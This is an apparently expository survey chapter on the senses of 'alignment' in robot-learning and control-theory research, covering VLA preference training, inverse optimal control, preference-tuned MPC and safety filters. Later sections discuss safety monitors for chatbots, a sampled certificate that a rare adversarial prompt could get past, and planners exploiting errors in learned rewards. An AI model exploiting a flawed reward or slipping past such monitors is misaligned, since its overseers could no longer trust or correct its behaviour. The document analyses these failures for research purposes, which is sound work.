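A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces robot movements. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced the term in *RT-2*.

Their method turns each movement into eight numbers. Seven describe how the robot's hand shifts along three axes, rotates around three axes, and opens or closes its gripper. The eighth signals the end of the task. The researchers divided each of the seven ranges of movement into 256 steps. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way along an axis, for example, 128 means no movement and 192 means 5 centimetres forwards. The model learns to produce these numbers from recorded demonstrations the same way it learned to produce words, by predicting the next token.

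The largest RT-2 model had 55 billion parameters and could choose a movement only one to three times a second. But it could apply knowledge from the web to physical tasks, for example by choosing a rock as an improvised hammer. VLAs have since become smaller. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 89 works and found that most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, while some with under a billion run on consumer graphics cards.

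When a robot's movements are represented as tokens, developers can train its controller much as they would train a chatbot. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they typically use ordinary language-model algorithms for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Along with the algorithms, developers adopt their names, calling imitation of demonstrations "supervised fine-tuning", later improvement of the model "post-training", and post-training on preferences "alignment".

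### Ranking a robot's attempts

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, were among the first to apply "preference alignment" to VLAs. A VLA that only imitates successful demonstrations never learns what failure looks like. The people who gave the demonstrations may also have had different priorities, such as speed or caution. Zhang and colleagues started with OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on demonstrations, and then repeated four steps:

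1. The robot attempts each task many times.
2. Software scores each attempt on whether it succeeded, how probable its actions were under the current policy, and how well it met an objective such as avoiding collisions.
3. The software pairs each of the best attempts with each of the worst, so five of each give 25 pairs.
4. The policy learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

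To score the objective, a vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping a box and carrying it to a pot, and picks out points to track. A language model then writes a formula for the cost of each stage. The software combines the costs as follows:

objective score = exp(−cost of stage 1) × exp(−cost of stage 2) × …

Costs of 0.1 for the first stage and 0.2 for the second give a score of 0.74. If the robot hits an obstacle while grasping the box and the first cost rises to 2, the score falls to 0.11. Even a perfect second stage would then raise it only to 0.14.

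Unlike the probability of a text, the probability of a robot's run depends partly on unknown physics. But DPO uses only the ratio between the run's probabilities under the new and old policies, and the physics contributes the same factor to both. It therefore cancels, which leaves

log ratio for a run = sum over its steps of log[ π(action given observation) / π_ref(action given observation) ]

If training makes every action in a 100-step run 1% more likely, the log ratio is about 1.

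On 30 tasks with a real robot arm, GRAPE succeeded 50% of the time. The same model succeeded 32% of the time after learning from demonstrations alone, and 39% after DPO on individual steps. In a simulated benchmark, GRAPE's average success rate was 43%. It fell to 37% without the objective score and to 34% without the label showing which attempts had succeeded, so the label contributed more than the score.

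Zhang and colleagues also trained versions for different objectives. In real-world tests, the safety version collided with objects in 30% of attempts, compared with 53% for the model trained only on demonstrations. The efficiency version needed fewer steps, 126 instead of 142, but its collision rate was 58%.

Zhang and colleagues describe their training as aligning the policy with human preferences. People choose the objective and set the cost thresholds, but models and formulas, not people, compare and rank the robot's attempts. If the collision formula tracks the box and the pot but not a cat between them, the ranking won't take the cat into account.

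### Making reasoning and movement agree

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they move, but better reasoning doesn't always lead to better movement. In *RoboAlign*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) built robot controllers on several models that specialise in reasoning about physical tasks. RoboBrain 2.0 had the highest reasoning scores of these models, but the controller built on it had the lowest success rate. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a gap between language and low-level actions, and they use "alignment" to mean closing that gap.

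They first fine-tuned a vision-language model on 2.28 million examples, so that it could reason about a scene and produce action tokens. They then used reinforcement learning on 12,800 further examples. The model writes some reasoning followed by a sequence of action tokens, and gets the reward

reward = (format score + accuracy) / 2

The format score is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of the recorded movement's tokens that the model gets right before its first mistake. If the model gets the first six of ten tokens right and the seventh wrong, its accuracy is 0.6. With the correct layout, its reward is then 0.8. The model produces five answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Reasoning that leads to accurate movements therefore becomes more common.

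To test the result, the researchers froze the model and trained a new component to turn its internal representations into movements. They used a real robot arm and two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and CALVIN. LIBERO has four groups of ten object-handling tasks. In CALVIN, a simulated arm follows chains of five instructions in an unfamiliar environment, and the score is the average number it completes in a row.

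| | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, success rate | 73.9% | 78.7% | 86.8% |
| CALVIN, instructions completed in a row | 2.16 | 1.89 | 2.57 |
| Real robot, success rate | 32.3% | 55.2% | 66.7% |

Kim and colleagues report improvements of 17.5%, 18.9% and 106.6% over "SFT baselines", meaning models after supervised fine-tuning, but these percentages compare the final model with the original one. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the gains are about 10%, 36% and 21%. Most of the improvement on LIBERO comes from one group of tasks, in which the robot must follow different instructions in the same scene.

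This method does not assess whether a movement is desirable. Kim and colleagues warn that if somebody aligns a model with "unsafe action trajectories", robots that use it may move unsafely. Such a robot would be misaligned in Russell's sense.

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) combines this meaning with preference training. A robot arm pushes blocks around a table and describes each step, for example as moving the green circle near the green star. A separate model scores how well each description fits the scene and the movement, and training favours the best-fitting description over the worst. The robot performed about as well as one trained only on descriptions written by people. Wulff and colleagues want robots to be transparent to the people working with them. That goal is closer to a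 human concern than accuracy on recorded movements is, although a robot can also accurately describe an action that people don't want.

### Matching human and robot videos

Videos of people handling objects are plentiful, while robot demonstrations take a lot of work to collect because somebody has to steer the robot through each one. A vision-language-action model (VLA) could learn from the human videos, but a pretrained network represents a hand picking up a cup very differently from a gripper doing the same thing. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call these representations "misaligned" in *HARP-VLA*.

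Their method uses pairs of videos in which a person and a robot do the same task. The researchers keep the network's representation of the human videos fixed and train a small module to change its representation of the robot videos. One of the training rules is

loss = max(0, margin + new distance − old distance)

where distance measures how much the representations of the two videos differ. If the old distance is 0.6 and the margin 0.2, the loss reaches 0 once the new distance is 0.4 or less. A second rule keeps each robot video closer to its own human partner than to the others, on average. Without it, the network could reduce the distances by making all the videos look alike.

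The network also learns *latent actions*, short codes for what changed between two frames. A code taken from the human video must help predict the next frame of the robot video, and vice versa, which discourages codes that fit only a hand or only a gripper. The VLA first learns to predict these codes from both kinds of video. It then learns, from a smaller amount of robot data, to turn the codes into motor commands.

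Given a video of a person or a robot, the original network identified the video's partner 44% of the time, and the adapted network did so 79% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues trained otherwise identical controllers on the two networks, average success on 18 simulated tasks rose from 38% to 47%. The full system completed an average of 4.48 instructions in a row on CALVIN, compared with 3.92 for the best of five other systems. On a real robot, it succeeded in 76% of trials, compared with 69% for the best alternative. Zhu and colleagues caution that the systems had different training data and camera inputs, so the last two comparisons don't isolate the effect of the matching. The rise from 38% to 47% is better evidence that the matching helps.

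Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of how robust a VLA is. Kadam reviews evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

### Learning from corrections

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a VLA that depends more directly on human judgement than GRAPE, RoboAlign or HARP-VLA. Robots running the model folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. People judged each attempt on several measures of quality, which the researchers combined into a label of success or failure. For most tasks, operators also took control during some attempts to correct mistakes.

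A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. Every step costs 1 point and failure costs a large number of points, so the value of a situation that leads to success is minus the expected number of steps left. The software then calculates the *advantage* of an action:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value after them − value now

Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs another 300 steps to finish a shirt. If it predicts 220 more after the next 50, the advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of schedule. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the network then predicts 340 more, the advantage is −90.

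The software labels actions with high advantages "positive" and the rest "negative", usually with a threshold that makes about 40% of the new data positive. It always labels human corrections positive, which assumes that the operators are right. The VLA trains on all the data and receives the label as part of its text input. During deployment, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

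This training more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One experiment focused on a specific human preference, that a folded T-shirt should have its collar facing up. The starting policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections or further demonstrations, the robot met the standard 97% of the time.

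Amin and colleagues describe their work as reinforcement learning from experience, with corrections, interventions and "coaching". The word "alignment" appears only in the titles of works they cite. They must have known the newer vocabulary, since one of them, Chelsea Finn, also co-wrote the original DPO paper.

The ideas that Amin and colleagues name as predecessors come from robotics and reinforcement learning. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published DAgger, which addresses a weakness of learning by imitation. A robot that drifts slightly off course reaches situations that no demonstration covered, makes more mistakes there and drifts further. DAgger lets the robot act, has an expert supply the right action for the situations it reached, and adds these answers to the training data. Amin and colleagues use a form of human-gated DAgger, a 2019 version in which the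 person decides when to take over. Learning from a store of recorded experience and giving a policy its advantage as an input are also older ideas. Amin and colleagues extended these methods to large pretrained models and kept the old names.

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used similar human data but called their method "preference alignment". A person watches the robot and takes control when it gets into trouble. The software marks the ten steps before the takeover as undesirable and the person's actions as desirable. The researchers adapted KTO, a language-model method that learns from separate good and bad examples rather than matched pairs, because a robot that has knocked over a glass can't return to the same situation and try something else.

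Unlike word tokens, action tokens with nearby numbers represent similar movements. If the right token is 128, then 129 is almost the same movement and 5 is a very different one, but ordinary training treats both as equally wrong. The method therefore gives more weight to desirable actions that the model's prediction misses by a long way, and to undesirable ones that it nearly repeats.

On four simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 48%, while DAgger-style training on the same data achieved 39%. The borrowed method therefore improved performance as well as bringing a new name. When the researchers changed the scenes and trained the model on a few examples of each change, average success rose by a similar amount, from 21% to 28%. The gain depended on the change. Success rose from 12% to 26% when a stick was placed at random in one task, but only from 10% to 12%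 with wood-grain blocks in another.

### Older meanings and the problem with counting

Roboticists were already using "alignment" for matching things in time and space. For example, a person and a robot rarely work at the same speed, so Zhu and colleagues use dynamic time warping, a method known from speech recognition since the 1970s, to find which frames of the two recordings correspond. If a hand's positions over four frames are 0, 1, 2, 3 and a gripper's over six frames are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, the method can pair each position with an equal one, so the recordings match perfectly despite their different lengths.

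Aligning coordinate frames means converting between two ways of measuring position. A camera measures a cup's position from the camera, while the robot's controller measures it from the robot's base. If the camera faces the base from 1 metre away and the cup is on the line between them, 0.4 metres from the camera, then it is 0.6 metres from the base. In general, the conversion is

position from the base = R × position from the camera + t

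where R is a rotation and t a shift.

| Use of the word | What should agree | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | The robot's objective and the person's | The robot clears away papers that somebody wanted left out |
| Preference alignment | The policy and a ranking of attempts | The robot keeps repeating low-ranked attempts |
| Language–action alignment | The robot's written reasoning and its movements | The plan mentions the red cup, but the hand goes to the blue one |
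| Representation alignment | A network's representations of human and robot videos | The network treats a hand and a gripper opening the same drawer as unrelated |
| Time alignment | The frames of two recordings | The software pairs a frame of reaching with a frame of lifting |
| Coordinate alignment | Positions from the camera and from the robot's base | The gripper closes 5 centimetres to the left of the cup |

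GRAPE, RoboAlign and HARP-VLA use "alignment" in three newer senses. Only one of these, preference alignment, can concern human values, and only if the rankings reflect what people want. GRAPE's rankings do this indirectly, through an objective that somebody chose.

Counting papers that contain "alignment" overstates the influence of AI safety on robotics. A title search for the word would find GRAPE, RoboAlign and Wulff's paper, and including "aligned" would add HARP-VLA, but none of the four involved asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Both searches would miss π\*0.6, which learned from human judgements of quality. Other researchers' descriptions of a paper don't always correct the count. Amin and colleagues write that GRAPE learns from human preferences, perhaps because its title suggests it.

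Even a search for "human values" would give misleading results. The title of *SmoothVLA* (2026) refers to aligning VLAs with physical constraints (here, smooth motion), but its related-work section mentions aligning models with human values. That passage closely resembles one in GRAPE. It lists the same three obstacles to training VLAs, with the same three citations. The phrase can evidently pass from one paper to the next as part of the standard background.

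AI safety did have an indirect influence through methods. GRAPE uses DPO, which came from RLHF, and Christiano and colleagues had an alignment motive when they developed the method behind RLHF in 2017. But roboticists were already training robots from ranked behaviour in 2011. The approach returned to robotics through language models, and GRAPE cites Christiano's paper but nothing by Akrour, Cheng or Wirth.

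## What did control theorists do with the idea of alignment?

Control theorists were working out objectives from behaviour decades before AI researchers began talking about alignment. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control system is optimal. He started with a controller and looked for a cost that it would minimise, whereas the usual problem is to find the best controller for a given cost. This approach is called inverse optimal control, and *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) describes it as an attempt to "reverse engineer" the cost function.

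### Finding the cost behind a controller

Take a cart whose speed an operator sets directly, so that its rate of change equals its input. Let x be the cart's distance from a target and u its speed. The operator always chooses u = −2x, so when the cart is half a metre away it moves back at 1 metre per second. The 2 is the feedback gain. Suppose the operator is trying to minimise

cost = total over time of (q × x² + r × u²)

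where q is the weight on error and r the weight on effort. With a gain of k, the distance shrinks exponentially from its starting value x₀, and the total comes to

cost = x₀² × (q + r × k²) / (2k)

The total penalty is lowest when k² = q/r, so a gain (k) of 2 implies that the operator weights squared error (q) four times as heavily as squared effort (r). If q is 4, r is 1 and the cart starts 1 metre away, the penalty is 2 for a gain of 2, and 2.5 for a gain of 1 or 4.

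Weights of 40 and 10 would lead to the same gain, so watching the operator reveals only their ratio. In *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that the same is true of systems with many variables, where multiplying every weight in the cost function by the same positive number leaves the best controller unchanged. Most researchers avoid this ambiguity by fixing the weights on effort in advance, but Cao and colleagues study what it takes to recover those weights.

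Some controllers work but don't minimise any sensible cost. Suppose the cart also drifts away from the target at a rate equal to its distance, so x changes at a rate of x + u. A gain of 1.5 still brings it back, but is optimal only if q/r is −0.75, which would mean the operator likes being off target. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) treats whether a suitable cost exists as a separate part of Kalman's problem. This question also matters for human behaviour, because a clumsy operator may have ordinary aims.

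The cart's ambiguity is mild compared with the one Ng and Russell found in inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. The engineer has already narrowed the possibilities by assuming that the cost is quadratic and penalises effort. Learning a reward with a neural network involves much weaker assumptions, so more has to be inferred from the data.

The unknown scale is also harmless for the cart, but it matters in RLHF, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, the size of the penalty for drifting. Comparisons give a reward model a scale only if we assume how consistently people choose.

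*Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) lists Russell's work on inferring rewards as a study of inverse optimal control in another mathematical setting. From a control theorist's perspective, inverse reinforcement learning was a new name for Kalman's question, applied to a new kind of system. Control theorists have mostly kept the older name, inverse optimal control. The references in *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (2026) range from Kalman's paper to a 2024 paper called "Inverse optimal safety filters". In much of this work, which has nothing to do with what people want, an engineer designs a controller that keeps a system stable, then looks for a cost it minimises as evidence that the design is good.

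### Tuning a controller by comparison

Many modern controllers use *model predictive control* (MPC). At each moment the controller plans the best inputs for the next few seconds, applies the first one, and plans again. A designer has to choose the weights in its cost function, and often can't easily tell from them how the system will behave. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes designers refining the cost function repeatedly until the behaviour meets their specifications. Automatic tuning needs a formula for good behaviour, and writing that formula may take as much trial and error as setting the weights by hand.

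Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, replaced the formula with a person who says which of two controllers did better. They used GLISp, an algorithm that Alberto Bemporad and Dario Piga had published the year before. It works in a loop:

1. The system runs with a new set of tuning parameters.
2. The person compares the result with an earlier one.
3. The software fits a smooth function of the parameters that agrees with the comparisons so far.
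4. It proposes the next parameters, balancing those that the function rates highly against those unlike anything it has tried.

A later version, *C-GLISp* (2021), tuned a simulated car's controller to keep its lane and avoid obstacles. In addition to giving a preference, the person says separately whether a run was feasible and whether it was satisfactory. The original version left these judgements implicit in the preference, so the software could not distinguish a slightly worse drive from an unacceptable one.

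In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) learned a controller's cost function from preferences between pairs of runs. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, treating a lower cost as a higher utility. They tested this on a simulated row of three masses joined by springs, which the controller had to bring to rest by pushing on the outer two. A program generated the preferences from a true cost function hidden from the learning software. The researchers then measured each learned controller by that true cost, scaled so that a controller with the true weights scored 1.

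| Comparisons used | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

Random weights predicted more than four in five comparisons correctly, yet they led to a cost 83% above the best. Going from 60 to 100 comparisons improved the predictions slightly but made the controller worse. Accuracy on comparisons is therefore a poor predictor of how well a controller will behave, as Lambert found for reward models and policies. The accuracy figures are also slightly too high, because the researchers trained 20 versions of each model and kept the one that did best on the test comparisons.

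The learned weights were often very different from the true ones, even when the behaviour was almost the same. The true cost had a separate term for each position and speed, while the learned costs usually had large terms combining them. Such weights are fine for tuning a controller, but it would be a mistake to read them as a description of what the person cares about.

In a second experiment, the program chose whichever run settled faster and used the size of the forces only to break ties. With 1,000 comparisons, the typical settling time fell from 10 steps to 8, but the average peak force rose to more than four times its level with random weights. Without the tie-break, settling took 5 steps and about 12 times the force. The researchers had removed the limits on force for this test, so the controller could use very large forces to settle faster.

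In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of questions. The earlier method had needed hundreds to outperform the controllers that generated its data. One of their strategies selects pairs whose outcome is hard to predict with the current model. On its own, this would favour pairs of nearly identical runs, which are always close to 50–50, so the score also rewards pairs that differ from each other and from pairs the person has already judged. The other strategy creates a new pair by running the latest learned controller and an older one from the same starting point. In simulation, both strategies produced behaviour closer to the stated preference than random questions did.

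### Is it RLHF yet?

Control theorists know about RLHF, but few who tune controllers use the name. Krupa and colleagues mention training language models as a common application of learning from preferences, and call their own method "preference-based learning". El Hasnaouy and colleagues do the same, and cite Wirth's survey and Christiano's Atari paper. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) uses "human preferences" in its title and cites the 2020 paper on MPC calibration.

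The abstract of the 2020 paper describes finding a "better" control policy, whereas Krupa and colleagues write of trajectories that "align with the expressed human preferences". The new wording did not change the problem they were solving.

*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does use the newer name. It starts with a model that already produces driving trajectories, fine-tunes it on human preferences, and adds a term that preserves its existing abilities. This resembles chatbot training much more than adjusting a controller's weights.

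Preference-based tuning came partly from outside control theory, though not from AI safety. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews methods for choosing the next experiment when each one is expensive. It reports that researchers outside control and robotics developed most of the versions that learn from comparisons. Control theorists extended these methods to their own systems.

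### Values as the objective, needs as constraints

Some control theorists began to study alignment as a subject in its own right once chatbots were in wide use. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argued that AI safety had concentrated on people's values and paid too little attention to their needs. Jaime Fisac had led the 2017 ChefWorld study of value alignment. In the new paper, *values* form the system's objective, which it should achieve as fully as possible. *Needs* are things whose violation could do unacceptable and often irreparable damage, so they become hard constraints that the system must satisfy at all times.

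Someone who asks a chatbot for investment advice values high returns but needs to avoid ruin. If a single score combines both, a high enough expected return can outweigh a small chance of ruin. A hard constraint on ruin prevents that tradeoff.

Control theorists enforce such constraints with a *safety filter*, which changes an action only when it would make a later failure unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac describe three parts:

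- a *fallback policy*, which tries only to avoid failure
- a *safety monitor*, which predicts whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action
- an *intervention scheme*, which lets the action through if it would and replaces it if not

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards stationary traffic 110 metres away, and the filter checks once a second. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. Holding the same speed for a second would leave 80 metres, so the filter allows it. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would leave 79 metres, but at 32 m/s the car would need 85 metres to stop, so the filter blocks it. A second later, with the traffic 80 metres away, holding speed would leave only 50 metres, so the filter brakes and the car stops 5 metres short of the traffic.

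The monitor's calculation resembles the Bellman equation, with a margin in place of a reward. The margin measures the distance from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. Leaving out chance events, the equation is

V(now) = max over the system's actions, min over other people's possible actions, of the smaller of [ margin now, V(next state) ]

The standard Bellman equation adds up rewards, so high rewards at one time can make up for low rewards at another. This equation instead keeps only the worst safety margin over time. If its value, V, is negative, failure is possible whatever the system does.

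Taking the minimum over other people's actions makes the filter cautious. How cautious depends on which actions the engineer rules out, and on what the engineer assumes about the road. If the road may be wet and the car may be able to brake at only 4 m/s², the filter has to allow 112.5 metres for stopping, and the car should already be braking. Control theorists use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions and behaviour that a guarantee covers. When they lack a good model of people, they usually assume the worst case, which can make a machine too cautious to be useful.

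### What replaces the stopping distance in a conversation?

Bajcsy and Fisac apply the filter to chatbots, using the example of a child who asks for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to get a bowl, which is harmless at that point, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave two messages later. A filter would change the reply to ask for a microwave-safe bowl. Here the actions are the chatbot's replies, and the state is its internal representation of the conversation. Under their theorem, no reply that passes the filter can lead to failure if the conversation starts in a safe state, the monitor predicts correctly, and the person behaves within the assumed limits.

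This does extend the mathematics, but it takes for granted the parts that are hard to supply. Engineers can calculate the 75 metres because they know the car's speed, its brakes and the laws of motion. Nobody has a comparable law for how a remark changes what a child will do. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest learning one by having language models imitate people. The prediction is then only as good as the imitation, which has to cover unlikely as well as typical behaviour.

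The constraint is also hard to write down. A crash is easy to define and detect, but a chatbot may not notice that a remark has deeply hurt someone. The theorem therefore concerns failures as the AI infers them, and it can hold even when people come to harm that the AI never recognised. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources of information about needs: rules set by the developers, common sense, what a person says directly (about an allergy, for example), and what the system can infer from that person's behaviour. The last two emerge only during the conversation, so part of the constraint is missing at the start.

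Choosing a fallback is also difficult. A car that has stopped before reaching traffic is usually safe. The obvious equivalent for a chatbot is to decline to answer, but that could be the most dangerous reply to somebody who has just taken an overdose.

The paper's evidence is a few exchanges with GPT-4, which Bajcsy and Fisac call anecdotal, and it includes no experiment with a working filter. GPT-4 identified a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard. Given a conversation about making popcorn, it flagged that the assistant had never checked whether the bowl was suitable. In both cases somebody had asked it to look for danger, whereas a filter would have to check every reply before sending it. Models have improved greatly since then and are better at spotting hazards, but that doesn't prove they catch every one. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that learned filters will probably offer only statistical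 assurances for the foreseeable future, and that very rare disasters could still get through.

### Does alignment need formal control theory?

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues more broadly that control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier's criticisms are that too much of this research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to compare or generalise, and that nobody has a systematic way to work out how one safety measure affects another. The paper proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from the hardware through training and the model's behaviour up to regulation. Each layer has its own measurements and means of intervention.

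A toy example connects two of the layers. Training adjusts the model's weights w, with some random noise, and the adjustments u are the control input. The model's behaviour is a single number, such as how toxic its text is:

behaviour = c · w + noise

where c is a known list of coefficients. The controller keeps behaviour close to a target at the lowest cost in adjustments, much as the operator did with the cart. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the noisy behaviour, and standard theory proves that the combination is optimal.

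The proof is correct, but the example leaves out the difficult part of alignment, which is finding c, or whatever complicated function should take its place. Developers can read their model's weights exactly, so they don't need to estimate them, but nobody knows how billions of weights combine to produce a lie or an insult. The example also assumes that the toxicity score measures the right thing. *Out of Control* is a position paper and supports its proposal with arguments and this example rather than an experiment.

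Perrier answers several objections:

- *Language models are too large and irregular for control theory.* Perrier replies that the field has methods for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. This is true when somebody can say how wrong the approximation might be, which is the missing piece for language models.
- *Studying a model's internal workings is a more direct route.* Perrier considers the two complementary, since a controller needs something to measure. This is the most convincing of the replies.
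- *Any precise objective invites the system to exploit its flaws.* Perrier points out that this applies to all optimisation, and that robust control can prepare for the worst case. But robust control protects against errors within a range that the engineer has specified, and a badly chosen objective may be wrong in a way that nobody thought to include.
- *Learning from experiments and gradual deployment works better.* Perrier wants experiments to continue within a formal framework that says when and how to adapt.

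### Generative models as systems to steer

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), published in November, describes the models themselves in much more detail. It presents a language model as four nested processes, each with a state that changes step by step. Information passes between tokens, a representation passes through the model's layers, a reply grows one token at a time, and a conversation proceeds through exchanges with the outside world. Training adjusts the weights on a slower timescale than any of these.

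These control theorists object to relying on RLHF because it requires a lot of computing, and small changes to the weights can undo its effects. Their more basic objection is that developers can't list in advance every situation in which the model will have to behave well. They want a controller that measures the model's behavior while it runs and corrects that behavior.

One such controller works between the layers. Researchers first fit a linear sensor to labelled examples, which turns the model's internal state h into a reading of some feature, such as how negative the text is:

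reading = W · h + b

The user sets an allowed range. If the reading is inside it, the controller does nothing. If the reading is too high, it makes the smallest change to h that brings it back to the limit:

change = (limit − reading) × W / |W|²

Suppose h has only two numbers, 2 and 1, W is (3, 4) and b is 0. The reading is 10. If the limit is 5, the change is −5 × (3, 4) / 25, or (−0.6, −0.8). The new state is (1.4, 0.2), which has a reading of 5.

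Like a safety filter, this controller leaves acceptable behaviour alone. But it reacts to the current reading and doesn't check whether a later failure has become unavoidable. The objection to RLHF also applies to the sensor, because researchers fitted it to examples collected in advance. In an unfamiliar situation the reading may no longer measure negativity, and the controller would then limit the wrong quantity.

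The experiments, which Amo Alonso and Pavone take from earlier papers, show that this kind of correction works for simple features. It reduced negativity in the language model Llama-3-8B without making the text less natural. On π0.5, a robot policy, it made a simulated arm move more slowly without lowering its success rate. Speed and sentiment are comparatively easy to measure, so a feature such as whether a model is trying to deceive somebody would be a much harder test.

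In another experiment, researchers tested what a user can achieve through conversation alone. They gave the model Gemma3-4B turn-by-turn feedback to make its writing more or less formal. After five turns, they could reliably reach barely half of the possible range of formality. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the rest as certified unreachable, at a stated level of confidence.

That certificate is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from sampling. If the researchers divide the range into Q cells, the number of attempts they need from each starting prompt is at least

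J = log(δ / Q) / log(1 − ε)

where δ is the accepted chance of error and ε is the smallest probability of reaching a cell that they want to detect. With ten cells and both numbers at 0.05, 104 attempts are enough. But if only one attempt in 1,000 reaches a cell, 104 attempts will miss it 90% of the time. An attacker who searches for that one prompt may well find it. The method is therefore better at showing what ordinary users can't get a model to do than at ruling out misuse.

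Much of Amo Alonso and Pavone's article renames existing work, though they insist that their view is "more than mere re-labeling". They say that all the techniques come from earlier work and that their contribution is the shared framework, in which they call RLHF's penalty for drifting an anchor and treat ordinary parts of a neural network as feedback. The sensor and the sampling method go beyond renaming because they lead to new measurements. Nobody has yet fulfilled the article's largest promise, which is to combine controllers so that a correction at one level doesn't upset another. Researchers have so far designed each controller separately.

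### What control theory took in return

Judging by these papers, more ideas went from control theory to AI than came back. Control theory had contributed to AI before. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that in 1960 Henry Kelley formulated backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, as a technique of optimal control. Hard constraints, safety filters and worst-case games were also established methods when control theorists proposed them for chatbots. In those proposals, control theorists took on a broader problem from AI, which included failures in a person's mind and constraints that the system has to learn from the people it serves.

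Research on over-optimisation borrowed more clearly from alignment. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, also from November, Bakshi and Bose (2026) asked whether a robot's planner exploits errors in a learned reward the way a language model does. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it generates 256 random variations on that policy's plan, simulates them, and scores them with a reward model trained on comparisons. It then averages the plans, giving higher-scoring ones more weight, and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. A temperature setting controls how strongly the average favours the best scores.

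Control theorists had used this kind of planner for years. Bakshi and Bose point out that its weights solve the same problem as RLHF, with the temperature corresponding to β and the random variations to the original model. Control theorists already had the mathematics, but the question of what happens when the score is slightly wrong came from work on language models.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that weren't marked as ties. With very gentle search, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With harder search, it failed in all 20, although the starting policy had succeeded every time. Across the tasks, harder search lowered the true return by up to 76%. A planner with the true reward usually gained from searching, so most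 of the loss came from the learned score.

Bakshi and Bose also proved how much a planner can safely gain. Suppose it puts equal weight on its k highest-scoring plans out of N. In the worst case,

true gain = gain according to the score − σ × √(N/k − 1)

where σ is the spread of the score's errors across the plans. Let σ be half the spread of the scores themselves, which is set to 1. The best 64 of 256 plans might score 1.3 above the average, so the guaranteed gain is 1.3 − 0.5 × 1.7, or about 0.4. The single best plan might score 2.8 above the average, but its guarantee is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16, or about −5. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no amount of searching is sure to help.

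A rule based on this result was the safest remedy they tested. On two tasks it kept 86–94% of the return of the planner's starting policy, so even with this rule the robot would have done slightly better without any search. The rule also requires someone to rank 100 pairs of plans to estimate σ, and it can't detect a bias that this person shares with the reward model. This limits how far Perrier's reply about robust control holds.

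Having people judge the planner's own behaviour helped most. Christiano and colleagues had found the same with Pong in 2017. GLISp collects such judgements automatically, because the person always sees what the latest controller does and can reject it.

Control theorists have made less use of MIRI's question about systems that resist correction. Perrier lists corrigibility among the topics of alignment research, but the weights in the toy example move as the controller directs. In Bajcsy and Fisac's game, the adversary represents the worst a user might do, and the AI's fallback policy acts in the user's interest. Their filter can override any of the AI's ordinary behaviour, including harmful behaviour, but the monitor relies on the AI's own internal state to determine when to do so. Engineers have never had to check for deception in an autopilot system, because an aircraft has no reason to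 mislead its autopilot.

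## What became of preference elicitation and social choice?

Preference elicitation deals with what to ask a person, and social choice theory with how to combine many people's wishes into one decision. RLHF raises both problems, because developers have to choose questions for their raters and then turn conflicting answers into a single reward model. Early systems used little from either field, but since about 2023 researchers have been returning to parts of both.

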